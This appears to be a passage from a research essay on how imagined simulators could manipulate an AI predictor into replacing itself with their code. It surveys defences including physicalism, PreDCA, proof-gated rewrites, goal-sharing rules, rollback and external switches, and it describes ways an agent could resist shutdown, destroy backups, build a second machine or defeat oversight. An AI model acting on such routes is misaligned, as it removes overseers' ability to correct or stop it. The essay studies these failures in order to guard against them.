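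*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* starts from the odd fact that an agent with the universal prior, before it has observed anything, finds it about as plausible that it is a clump of dust in outer space as that it is a robot. This is because either hypothesis needs a bridge rule of about the same length to connect it to the agent's observations. The agent has to learn from experience that it is a particular program, which its designers already knew. A physicalist agent instead begins with its own source code and asks whether the universe is running that code.

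### Which programs the universe runs

A physicalist hypothesis describes both the state of the physical universe, in whatever terms suit the physics, and the output of every program. It includes program outputs because no agent can work out all of mathematics in advance. It also describes how the two are related. Suppose a computer tests whether a certain large number is prime, then turns a lamp green if it is and red if it isn't. The agent doesn't know the answer, but it knows that the lamp's colour will match it.

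The bridge transform is a mathematical operation that takes such a hypothesis and determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would have been different had the program's output been different. The lamp passes this test because its color depends on the program's answer. If someone rewires the lamp to stay green whatever the answer, and nothing else depends on the answer, the universe is not running the program.

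The link can also be probabilistic. Suppose the lamp is green with probability 0.9 if the number is prime and 0.3 if it isn't. The two cases share a probability of 0.3 on green and 0.1 on red, for a total of 0.4. Within that shared part, the lamp's color doesn't depend on whether the number is prime, so there is at most a 0.4 chance that the universe isn't running the program.

In the formal definition, a "computational universe" is a complete list of program outputs. The transform considers every belief about three things: the correct list, the physical state, and the set of lists that fit the physical facts. It accepts a belief that passes two tests:

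1. The correct list is always in the set.
2. Swap the correct list for others in any way, throw out the cases where the new list isn't in the set, and then ignore the set. What remains must be something the original hypothesis allows.

Mathematics may vary freely as long as everything physics records about it stays the same. If a program has the same output in every list in a set, the universe is running that program.

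This is why the theory needs infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which can leave a question completely open. Kosoy has explained that with ordinary probability distributions, the transform would imply that almost every program is always running.

The agent's own code is one of the programs, taking a history as input and returning an action. If the physical world depends on what that code returns for the history "an ordinary afternoon", then an agent with that history exists somewhere in the universe. The hypothesis doesn't need to specify which planet the agent is on or which camera it sees through, so its complexity comes only from the laws of physics.

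The simulators' hypothesis doesn't need a bridge rule either, so it loses the advantage of a shorter one. Kosoy and Appel say that attacks by simulators remain possible but that the malign hypotheses should no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. An agent could then use methods in which it waits for its hypotheses to agree.

That conclusion also depends on how simple our laws of physics are. In the invented lengths used earlier, removing both bridge rules leaves 400 bits for ordinary physics and 360 for the simulation. The simulation would still be favored by 40 bits, or about a trillion to one, because the simulators' universe has simpler laws. Physicalism makes the two hypotheses similarly probable only if our laws are nearly as simple as those of any universe whose inhabitants would simulate us.

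### Theorems and hopes

Kosoy and Appel proved several basic properties of the bridge transform for finite sets of programs and physical states. Applying the transform to its own output changes nothing. Adding information to a hypothesis never makes the result less informative. They also showed that a physicalist agent evaluates its policies just as an ordinary agent does when the world has a clean boundary between agent and environment and no other computation is entangled with the agent's choices.

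None of these results concerns simulators. Nobody can yet prove that the true hypothesis gets a reasonable share of the weight, because Kosoy and Appel left the definition of a natural simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses to future work. They also left open any bound on regret, though they expected one to be achievable if an experiment could reveal the true hypothesis at little loss to the agent. The simulators deny the agent such an experiment. Kosoy has since written that an agent can't in general learn which physical hypothesis is true, because of traps. She thinks it can learn about mathematics if it has ample computing power and its calculations have no side effects.

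Kosoy and Appel also listed agreement theorems as possible future work. In Kosoy's story, the Holy One has much more reason to believe in simulators than a milkmaid does, because simulators would have little reason to target a milkmaid. An ordinary AI and its user can differ in the same way, because each sees the world from its own position and only the AI's position attracts simulators. Physicalist hypotheses describe the world from no particular position, so Kosoy suspects that two physicalist agents in one universe would come to share beliefs. If so, an AI would never act on a simulation hypothesis that its user couldn't rationally accept.

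She hasn't proved this. Agreement also wouldn't guarantee truth, because the user would approve the replacement if the evidence available to both of them favoured the simulators. Finally, the theorem would apply to a user who reasons as an ideal physicalist, and real users don't reason that way.

A designer can't count on an ordinary agent to become a physicalist by itself, either. Kosoy and Appel argue that a highly intelligent agent of AIXI's type gives physicalism a low prior weight, because a description of physicalism in that agent's terms must include the agent's whole source code. Such an agent would need a great deal of data to learn physicalism. Kosoy has suggested that it might still do so if one of its hypotheses is a physicalist reasoner that tries to predict well to keep its weight. But that reasoner would have its own goals, so the agent would have replaced one manipulative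 hypothesis with another.

### The monotonicity objection

The original bridge transform can establish that the universe is running a program but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small process that depends on the program's output. Kosoy and Appel show that an agent's preferences must fit this asymmetry, so the agent can't count it as a loss if the universe runs more programs. They call this the monotonicity principle.

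Suppose an agent cares only about two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. It must rate having both at least as highly as having either, and having either at least as highly as having neither. It can't judge red rooms so unpleasant that it would be better off never existing. For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself is never bad. For an agent that cares about the world, the worst possible outcome is the destruction of everything that matters. Most people, however, can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing.

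Such an agent would also have a strong reason to resist being shut down if it were selfish. But the principle limits what simulators can threaten. They could threaten to withhold things the agent values, but running something horrible would not count as harm. The floor on utility in the previous section has the same effect, and neither limits what simulators can promise.

Kosoy and Appel offered several responses, including that humans aren't perfect physicalists, that the formalism contains a mistake, and that people should accept the strange conclusion. They thought the practical damage might be small, because an AI would go wrong mainly when choosing between the end of everything and something worse. A year later, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory.

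*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which credits Kosoy with all of its mathematics, removes the principle by changing the transform. The new "conservative" version keeps only the accounts of what the universe runs in which physics reveals as little as possible about mathematics, then adds what is needed to make the result a valid hypothesis. With this version, an agent can conclude that a program isn't running, so it can have preferences that the old version ruled out.

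Kosoy and Appel considered a shortcut of this kind in 2021 and warned that it would break one of the transform's useful properties and probably hurt learning somewhat. A footnote in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* confirms with a small example that the property fails. A program returns either 1 or 2, and the physical world has only one possible state. An agent that knows nothing about the answer concludes with confidence that the universe isn't running the program. If it then learns that the answer is 1, it concludes that the universe is running the program, a possibility it had already ruled out.

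The post calls the lack of a theory of learning the biggest remaining hole in physicalism. It also notes that formal guarantees will need assumptions, such as that the agent's memory is uncorrupted. The replacement case doesn't require false memories, so assuming an uncorrupted memory wouldn't rule it out.

### Simulators who compete for an embedded predictor

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor considers what would happen if this sort of repair succeeded. She supposes that someone has invented a "naturalized" predictor, which takes into account that it is a machine somewhere in the universe. It no longer has the universal prior's blind spot, but it now has to infer which machine it is.

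That question makes our predictor vulnerable to the aliens she imagines, who feed their own predictors our data followed by a manipulative message. If there are a thousand such predictors for every one that people built, and ours weights them all equally, it assigns a probability of about 0.999 to seeing an alien message next. The aliens don't need a short program for this, only enough resources to outnumber the predictors people built.

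Taylor points out that even if a designer told the predictor to ignore simulations, the aliens could use real planets made to look like Earth, much like Adversaria's copies of Predictoria. She calls these planets zoos. The predictor would correctly believe that it was on a physical planet but be mistaken about which one.

Her next idea is to weight each predictor by how much of the universe depends on its decisions. If the original Earth matters a million times more than each of a thousand zoos, the probability of an alien message falls to about 0.001. But the designer has to specify in advance which parts of the universe matter. If the measure wrongly treats some barren region as valuable, the aliens can put each zoo in charge of such a region, which makes every zoo seem as important as Earth and raises the probability back to 0.999. Taylor and Christiano were both pessimistic about getting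 the measure right before having a predictor to work with.

She also doubted that a penalty on computing time would help, because a hypothesis can briefly estimate how likely Earth is to be a zoo without simulating the aliens' universe. The one encouraging case she reported is Christiano's example of a neural network that never reuses its parameters. It needs a separate parameter for every step of computation, which leaves little room for a hidden reasoner. It is also a very inefficient way to build a predictor.

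A commenter replied that nobody needs to write down a measure of importance, because an agent that cares about consequences will act as though it is on the original Earth whenever its choices matter more there. But the commenter added that the agent must already have the right goals. If it learns them by watching a person, aliens who can distort its predictions about that person can also distort its goals.

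The same commenter divided the problem into two tiers. The first is to make the true hypothesis's weight comparable to the weights of the malign ones, perhaps by letting the agent refer to its own source code with little penalty. The second is to act well while both kinds of hypothesis have substantial weight. Physicalism addresses the first tier, and the cautious agents of the previous section address the second.

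A physicalist agent would also treat Taylor's numbers differently. In that theory, a universe either runs a computation or doesn't, and there is no definite number of times that it runs one. A thousand exact copies of the agent therefore carry no more weight than the original. The agent considers the consequences of its code returning "install" everywhere that code is running. The aliens gain nothing by running more copies than there are originals, but they can still offer to run something that the agent values.

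### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues model the agent as part of its world in a different way. Their agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its hypotheses must also cover how it changes as it learns.

Such an agent can treat its own decision as evidence about others. If two programs share an origin, one description can cover much of both, so a universe that contains similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one whose agents have nothing in common. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with a simplicity prior therefore always expects some connection between its policy and its environment. They present this as a reason to use evidential decision theory.

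The guarantees require the true universe to be among the agent's hypotheses. This is hard to arrange when the universe contains other agents that are predicting the first one, because each agent's model would have to include the others' models of it. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the solution, called a reflective oracle, in 2015.

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle, such as whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above one half. Suppose a program queries the oracle about itself, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction. With such an oracle, agents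 can hold consistent predictions of each other however many levels deep the reasoning goes.

None of this would save the agent in the replacement case. The hypotheses include every computable universe, so they include the simulators' universe. But a universe in this framework is still a rule that generates one agent's actions and observations, so a hypothesis built on physics needs a bridge rule to specify which physical events those are, and the simulators' bridge rule is still shorter.

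Self-prediction lets the agent foresee what its successor will do. But the chess agent that installed the simulators' code already foresaw this, and it went ahead because it expected the reward to come from elsewhere. Evidential reasoning would give the agent a slight reason to refuse a bare threat, but no reason to refuse a promise.

Reflective oracles might even make the attack easier. One doubt about the malign prior was that simulators living inside a program can't compute a prior that covers all programs, so they would have to guess what an agent using that prior will believe. If the simulators' universe also has access to the oracle, they can use it to predict the agent exactly. No physical machine contains such an oracle, so this matters only for the idealised theory.

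### Working out whose goals count

An AI that believes in simulators may decide, as the Holy One did, that they are its real makers and that it should serve them. In 2022, Kosoy proposed PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) to prevent this. The method uses physicalism to decide which agent the AI should help.

In each of its hypotheses, the AI first works out which programs the universe was running before anyone switched the AI on. It then picks out the programs that behave like agents and could have prevented the AI from existing. These programs, called its precursors, include the person who pressed the start button and perhaps the person's cat, which could have chewed through the power cable.

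To tell whether a program behaves like an agent, the AI looks for a goal that the program pursues well. Any program perfectly pursues the goal of doing exactly what it does, so the method penalises goals with long descriptions. Suppose Alice chooses four times from a basket that always holds twenty kinds of fruit and vegetable, ten of them red. She takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato.

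| Possible goal | Chance that random picks would do as well | Bits of fit | Bits to describe (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take red things | 1 in 16 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Take exactly this list | 1 in 160,000 | 17 | 20 | −3 |

The AI concludes that Alice wants red things.

Next, it classifies the precursors to find its user. One test is how quickly an agent and the AI can affect each other, which favours someone sitting at the keyboard. Kosoy also suggested using a rough model of human thinking to exclude everyone else. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains a malign precursor, such as a simulator. It then adopts the user's goals, inferred from the user's behaviour before the AI existed. The AI can't improve its score by manipulating the user, because it can't change that earlier behaviour.

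Martín Soto, who wrote a summary and a critique of PreDCA, doubted that the bridge transform finds the programs that are actually running. Suppose one program searches for a proof that a theory is contradictory, another searches for evidence that it is consistent, and exactly one of them will succeed. A universe that runs the first program also contains the answer to the second, so the transform would report that both are running. Kosoy replied that this causes no problem in the case of people, because a simulated person computes many things besides one final answer, and the transform won't report all of those unless something in the universe is computing them.

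Soto worried mainly that the AI has to search an enormous range of hypotheses to find the true one, and that simulators could fill that range with agents that resemble humans as closely as the classifier requires. The designers would then have replaced a search for safe programs with an equally large search for safe hypotheses. Kosoy answered that cryptographers also face a vast range of possible attacks, yet have protocols that resist all of them under certain assumptions. She hoped to turn her informal arguments into a theorem of the same kind.

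By then, she had simplified the classification and no longer thought it needed a model of human thinking. Any agent whose exchanges with the AI were fast enough would count as a user, and the AI would discard every hypothesis that had no user or more than one.

Suppose the limit is one second and the person at the keyboard takes half a second. Under the ordinary hypothesis, only that person qualifies. Under the simulation hypothesis, simulators who control everything the AI sees could respond in a tenth of a second. Both they and the simulated person qualify, so the AI rejects the simulation hypothesis.

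Soto asked whether the simulators could slow the simulated person down until only the simulators were within the limit. Kosoy said they couldn't, because the simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can see, or the AI's observations will refute it. It must therefore compute the person and the AI responding to each other at the speed the AI observes. Soto pointed out that the AI doesn't observe every detail, so the simulators could add tiny delays inside the person's brain. Kosoy replied that a person slowed by a tiny amount would still be within the limit.

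Such a mismatch would expose the simulators while the original AI was still in charge, unlike the broken promise in the replacement case.

Kosoy was more concerned about a simulation that contains only a rough sketch of the person. If the sketch were good enough to produce what the AI sees but too crude to count as an agent, the simulators would be the only user left. She thought the theory might need a definition of a "coarse-grained" agent, unless any adequate sketch turned out to be an agent with similar goals.

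The speed test also seems to miss simulators who prepare everything in advance. Suppose they write the whole simulation, including the promised reward, and then leave it to run. They exchange nothing with the AI, so the simulated person is its only user and the test does not rule out the hypothesis. The AI has identified the right person and adopted the right goals, but it still expects that installing the simulators' code would fulfil those goals very well. The earlier version of PreDCA could catch this only if the AI recognised the absent simulators as malign precursors.

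### Refusing to think about distant minds

Kosoy and Appel note that a simulation hypothesis can influence an AI only if the AI can predict the simulators' motives in some detail, which requires a theory of the civilisations that other universes tend to produce. An AI that designs drugs or runs a power grid has no obvious need for such a theory. Arbital's contributors therefore proposed building early advanced AIs that don't model distant superintelligences at all.

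Christiano doubted that designers could enforce such a rule. They would need a way to identify the forbidden hypotheses, and a program that describes a universe has no explicit marker showing that simulators will evolve in it. A ban on simulation hypotheses would also fail to cover Taylor's zoos, because they are real planets. Excluding every hypothesis that contains distant intelligent life instead might exclude the true one.

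The participant who couldn't imagine stabbing his family because of an argument about simulations was more hopeful. He thought designers might give an AI a motive, like the one people seem to have, against letting such arguments overhaul its whole view of the world. Kosoy could imagine training an AI to avoid such conclusions but didn't think it would be easy.

There is also an argument that a capable AI would remove the block. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that the forbidden question matters, and that answering it would then be worth 0.8. Removing the block has an expected value of 0.008. If removing it takes resources worth less than that, the AI will do so, for the same reason that it would replace a slow search routine. The AI's goals give it no reason to keep the block, because the block restricts how it thinks and isn't one of its goals.

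That argument fails for an AI that gives the forbidden hypotheses a probability of exactly zero, as it would if it had Nelson's axiom that its world is not a simulation. Such an AI would see no value in investigating them and no reason to change its mind, whatever it observed. The designers would have to be certain that the axiom was true and that it covered every hypothesis they feared.

Even then, the AI could lose the block without meaning to. The AI might train a new predictor on the same data and install it because it makes fewer errors on every available test. The new predictor would learn whatever hypotheses fit the data and would lack the axiom unless the AI copied it over. The AI would have little reason to copy it, since it has never seen the axiom improve a prediction.

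## Restricting which successors an agent may install

If designers restrict only what an AI believes, such as by giving it an axiom, it can replace itself with a better predictor that lacks the axiom without breaking any rule. The designers could instead restrict the replacement, such as by requiring a proof that the new code is better or requiring that it keep the old goals.

### Proof before every rewrite

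*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that run in parallel. One part interacts with the world, perhaps badly. The other searches systematically for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new program, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher.

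If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching, so the proof compares the new program with everything the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine never accepts a small improvement that would prevent a larger one. He also argues that it can't adopt a "bogus" utility function with unfounded promises of big rewards, because the proof has to use the present utility function.

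In the replacement case, the unfounded assumption is in the machine's model of the world. A Gödel machine needs axioms about how its environment may respond, which can be as broad as a prior over all computable environments. It also accepts the current contents of its memory, including its inputs, as theorems. If someone forges a sensor reading, it is still true that the reading arrived, so only the axioms about the environment can allow for the forgery.

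Suppose those axioms imply odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the simulation, in which installing the simulators' code brings a utility of 1 and refusing brings 0. Installing is then worth at least 1024/1025 and refusing at most 1/1025, whatever the machine or its successor does afterwards. This gives a short, valid proof from wrong axioms that the machine should install the code.

Requiring proof might still keep the odds from getting that high. The case for the simulation hypothesis relies on guesses about what distant civilisations want, which nobody has derived from axioms, and Schmidhuber says the machine ignores any change it can't prove useful. But most good rewrites also depend on uncertain facts, so he gives the machine axioms for reasoning about probability and expected reward. The machine might be able to use these to estimate what simulators would do.

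One of his suggested priors, the Speed Prior, gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute, which would make the simulators' slow universe less probable. In that case, the prior protects the machine, and requiring proof adds no further protection.

### Löb's obstacle

Requiring proof also blocks changes that are plainly safe. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent much like a Gödel machine. The agent has a default action for each observation and takes a different action only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good.

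Suppose this agent wants to install a slightly improved version of itself that acts on proofs in the same way. It can't foresee every proof its successor will find, so it has to argue in general that the successor will depart from its default only after proving that doing so is no worse, and that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, the agent is trying to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

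Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows why it can't. The theorem applies to any statement S for which the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".

1. Construct a statement L that means "if L is provable, then S is true". Standard techniques for making statements refer to themselves allow this.
2. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L, it can prove S. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then S is provable".
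3. By the original supposition, S is true if it is provable. The system therefore proves "if L is provable, then S is true", which is L.
4. The system has now proved L, so it can prove that L is provable, and S follows.

An agent that trusts its own proofs about S can therefore prove S, even if S is false. If S is "0 = 1", the system contradicts itself. If S is "this action is at least as good as the successor's default", the agent can prove this about every action and so concludes that the default is the worst possible policy.

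Fallenstein and Soares show that the problem doesn't depend on the details of formal logic. In their procrastination paradox, an agent wants to press a button but doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a sound argument that a later version will. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it can safely wait. Every version reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button.

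An agent that can't trust its later self to press the button presses it immediately. Fallenstein and Soares therefore warn that any solution to the Löbian obstacle must not reintroduce the procrastination paradox.

They argue that the obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, which compares a rewrite with carrying on as it is. The machine can't prove that its own proof system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, it could prove anything, so it might happen to approve the best possible action without the rewrite. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that a rewrite would be strictly better than carrying on. Schmidhuber expects that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, but on this analysis the machine can't prove even that.

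The proof in favour of installing the simulators' code avoids the obstacle because it doesn't depend on trusting anyone's later reasoning. The promise and the threat determine which option is better, regardless of what the successor or the machine would do later. An agent of this kind could therefore be free to install the simulators' code even if it couldn't install a faster copy of itself.

### Approving an equal

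Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, model agents that approve building highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Fallenstein and Soares describe the simplest method from that work, which gives each successor a weaker proof system. An agent at level 7 can prove that level 6 is reliable, an agent at level 6 can prove the same of level 5, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent reaches the bottom level and can't use the argument again.

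In 2013, Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems in which each can prove that the next is reliable, but only for statements that a computer could check one moment at a time, such as "up to time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world". Fallenstein and Soares extend this to sums of discounted rewards, provided the rewards are computable. They still call a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

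Another approach does not require proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Switching to probabilistic reasoning isn't enough on its own, since Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox arises in almost the same form in one probabilistic system.

Demski and colleagues say that an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second, given the opportunity. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier versions of an agent trust later ones, at least with respect to changes that would remove those properties.

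The first result is a proof that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its world is "fair", meaning that utility depends only on outward behaviour. In a fair world, for example, a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron does no better than one that only pretends to and then behaves exactly as the rewired robot would. Some assumption like this is necessary, because an environment could otherwise give agents lower utility simply for staying the same.

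Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has fixed every choice in advance has no later decisions to trust. A realistic agent can't predict exactly what its later self will do. They therefore prove a similar result for an agent that chooses one action at a time and knows only the rule by which it will choose later. The second result needs much stronger assumptions.

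One condition is that the agent's separate choices work well together. Suppose it earns $10 for pressing a green button on both of two occasions, $5 for pressing a red one both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now, even though a rewrite that fixed both choices at green would earn it more. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be before knowing what it is, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you find it. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a working note, relaxes this second condition. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, a rewrite can look at most ε better to it than not rewriting.

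In the replacement case, if the simulators reward only the installation of their code, the world isn't fair and the theorems don't apply. If they reward outward behaviour, the world is fair and the agent has no reason to change its code, because it can do everything the simulators' program would have done without installing it. The simulators still get the behaviour they want.

The more realistic theorem also covers only rewrites that change a single response, so it doesn't apply to a complete replacement. Demski and colleagues hope to relax that limit but expect some limits to remain for agents that learn. They write that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is because it won't observe the consequences in finite time.

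### Later beliefs that someone has corrupted

These theorems evaluate every choice using the agent's original prior, so they don't address whether the agent should trust later beliefs that somebody has tampered with. *Legitimate Deliberation*, a post on AI alignment, takes up that question. It discusses van Fraassen's reflection principle, according to which agents should always endorse their own future opinions. People have good reasons not to. For example, your opinion next year about what you ate yesterday will be less reliable than your opinion today, and your opinions on most things are less reliable when you are drunk.

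An AI that endorsed all its future beliefs would be easy to correct in one respect, because it would shut down on Tuesday if it expected people to tell it on Wednesday that it should have done so. But it might also seize control of its own feedback and then tell itself that doing so was right. The post therefore proposes that an AI endorse a future belief only to the extent that it expects to reach it legitimately, meaning by good reasoning and without manipulating people or taking over the feedback.

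In the replacement case, the agent's beliefs are corrupted before the rewrite. The agent assigns probability 0.999 to being in the simulation. It expects its successor to become certain that it is in the simulation with probability 0.999, and certain that it is in the ordinary world with probability 0.001. The successor's expected credence in the simulation is therefore 0.999, the same as the agent's own, so the agent satisfies the reflection principle exactly. The agent would also be right to trust the successor's beliefs about the simulation, which will be more accurate than its own, but the successor's goals are the problem.

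To refuse the code, the agent would have to question whether its present beliefs are legitimate. A comment under the post suggests a way to limit the influence of such beliefs. One part of the agent could work out what manipulative minds would do, while a barrier keeps its conclusions from other parts that they might influence badly. The designer would then have to decide which conclusions may cross the barrier, since some warnings about manipulation are true and useful.

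According to the post, legitimacy is probably too complex for a simple definition, and a definition that rules out many ways of manipulating people but misses some could easily be catastrophic. The hope is that people and AIs can refine the definition together. This gives an AI time to correct a poor first version only if it doesn't replace itself in the meantime.

### Requiring the same goals

A designer could also forbid the agent from installing any successor with a different utility function, whatever the expected benefit. Such a rule is stronger than a preference. The chess agent installed the simulators' code even though it met the conditions under which Everitt and colleagues consider self-modification harmless. Under the rule, it would have refused even at odds of a billion to one, and would then have seen that no punishment followed.

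The rule would also make the agent refuse offers from a benefactor who really would do great good in return for a change of goal. Such offers are probably rare enough for a designer to accept the loss. The rule would still allow the bank's security module, because the module does not change the trading program's goal.

If an agent could install only successors that share its utility function, simulators who expected this rule could offer a program with the same utility function and a different prior, chosen so that obeying the simulators always seems the best way to pursue the goal. The rule would have to cover beliefs too, but requiring identical beliefs would forbid ordinary upgrades, because a better predictor makes different predictions. Comparing goals is also hard unless a program stores its utility function in one labelled place.

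The rule also has to define a successor. The simulators could promise the same reward for something that leaves the agent's code untouched.

| What the simulators ask for | Whether a goal-sharing rule forbids it |
|---|---|
| Replace the agent's code with theirs | Yes |
| Install code with the agent's goal and beliefs they have chosen | Only if the rule also covers beliefs |
| Build a second machine that runs their code | Only if the rule covers everything the agent builds |
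| Give another agent its passwords and equipment | No |
| Keep the present code and follow their instructions | No |

Suppose building the second machine uses resources worth a tenth of the reward. In the earlier example, the agent then values building it at 0.9 × 0.999, or about 0.90, and refusing at 0.0008. If the rule stops the agent from rewriting itself, it will build the machine.

Fallenstein and Soares's agent has no such gap, because their model treats rewriting code like any other action and requires a proof for both. But that proof relies on the agent's beliefs about its environment, which the simulators have influenced. A goal-sharing rule works whatever the agent believes, but only for the actions it names. It is hard to extend the rule to every action that would give the simulators control, because the agent would have to use the same beliefs to predict which actions those are.

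### Delay and rollback

A designer could make the agent wait between choosing a rewrite and carrying it out. With a discount factor of 0.9, a ten-step wait lowers the value of installing the code from 0.999 to about 0.35, still far above 0.0008. The agent also learns nothing while it waits. Waiting helps if someone who doesn't share the agent's beliefs reads the new code during the wait and can cancel the change.

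Rollback allows a rewrite and reverses it if it turns out badly. Schmidhuber describes an earlier method of his, the success-story algorithm, which periodically checks how much reward a program has earned and undoes any self-modification that has not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. If the agent earned 0.8 per step before installing the simulators' code and earns nothing afterwards, a check ten steps later would restore the old code after a loss of 8 in reward.

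The restored agent must also receive the record of those ten steps. If the backup restores its old memory along with its old code, the agent will again give the simulation odds of 1,024 to 1 and reinstall the code. With the record, it has the falsifying evidence, which arrived after the code was installed and which only its successor would otherwise have had.

In Schmidhuber's version, the self-modifying program helps determine when the checks happen, so the simulators' code could postpone them indefinitely, or earn 0.8 per step until it could delete the backup. Performance tests have the same problem. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system that rewrites its own code, scores each new agent on tasks and keeps a growing archive of agents. Someone could restore older code from the archive, but a program that behaves well until it has control would also score well on the tasks.

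The agent has little reason to protect a backup. Even a perfect one would be worth at most about 0.0008 to it, the same as the test that would have revealed the true hypothesis. The agent would destroy its backup if the simulators made that a condition of their reward. The backup and the schedule of checks therefore have to be out of reach of both the agent and its successor. Even then, restoring the code doesn't undo what the successor has already done, such as copying itself to other computers.

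### A switch that other people control

People could require the agent's hardware to run only programs they have approved, or keep a switch that stops the agent. The agent would still have an incentive to get past these safeguards. If an attempt to install the code had a 1% chance of success, it would be worth about 0.011 to the agent, more than ten times the value of giving up. The safeguards therefore have to withstand repeated attempts.

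Demski and colleagues describe an AI's acceptance of correction as a form of trust in people. Such an AI does not want to encourage, prevent or otherwise manipulate their decisions about it. The agent in the replacement case lacks this trust because it believes that anyone who stops the rewrite will cause great harm.

Telling the agent to follow people's future judgement wouldn't solve this. The agent is 99.9% sure that the rewrite will lead to something wonderful, so it also expects people to be glad of it afterwards. An AI that acts on the feedback it predicts, as in *Legitimate Deliberation*, could take that expected approval as permission. The feedback would look legitimate to it, since it expects people to approve of a real benefit without being manipulated. The people who control the switch have to make the decision themselves, before the rewrite.

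Overseers also need evidence about the new code's safety that doesn't come from the agent's prior, so they can't rely on another predictor with the same prior. Reading the code or testing it on an isolated computer would give more independent evidence, although neither is certain to reveal what a capable program will do later. Overseers would also have to control the agent's money, tools and network access, because locking one computer doesn't stop the agent from building a second machine.
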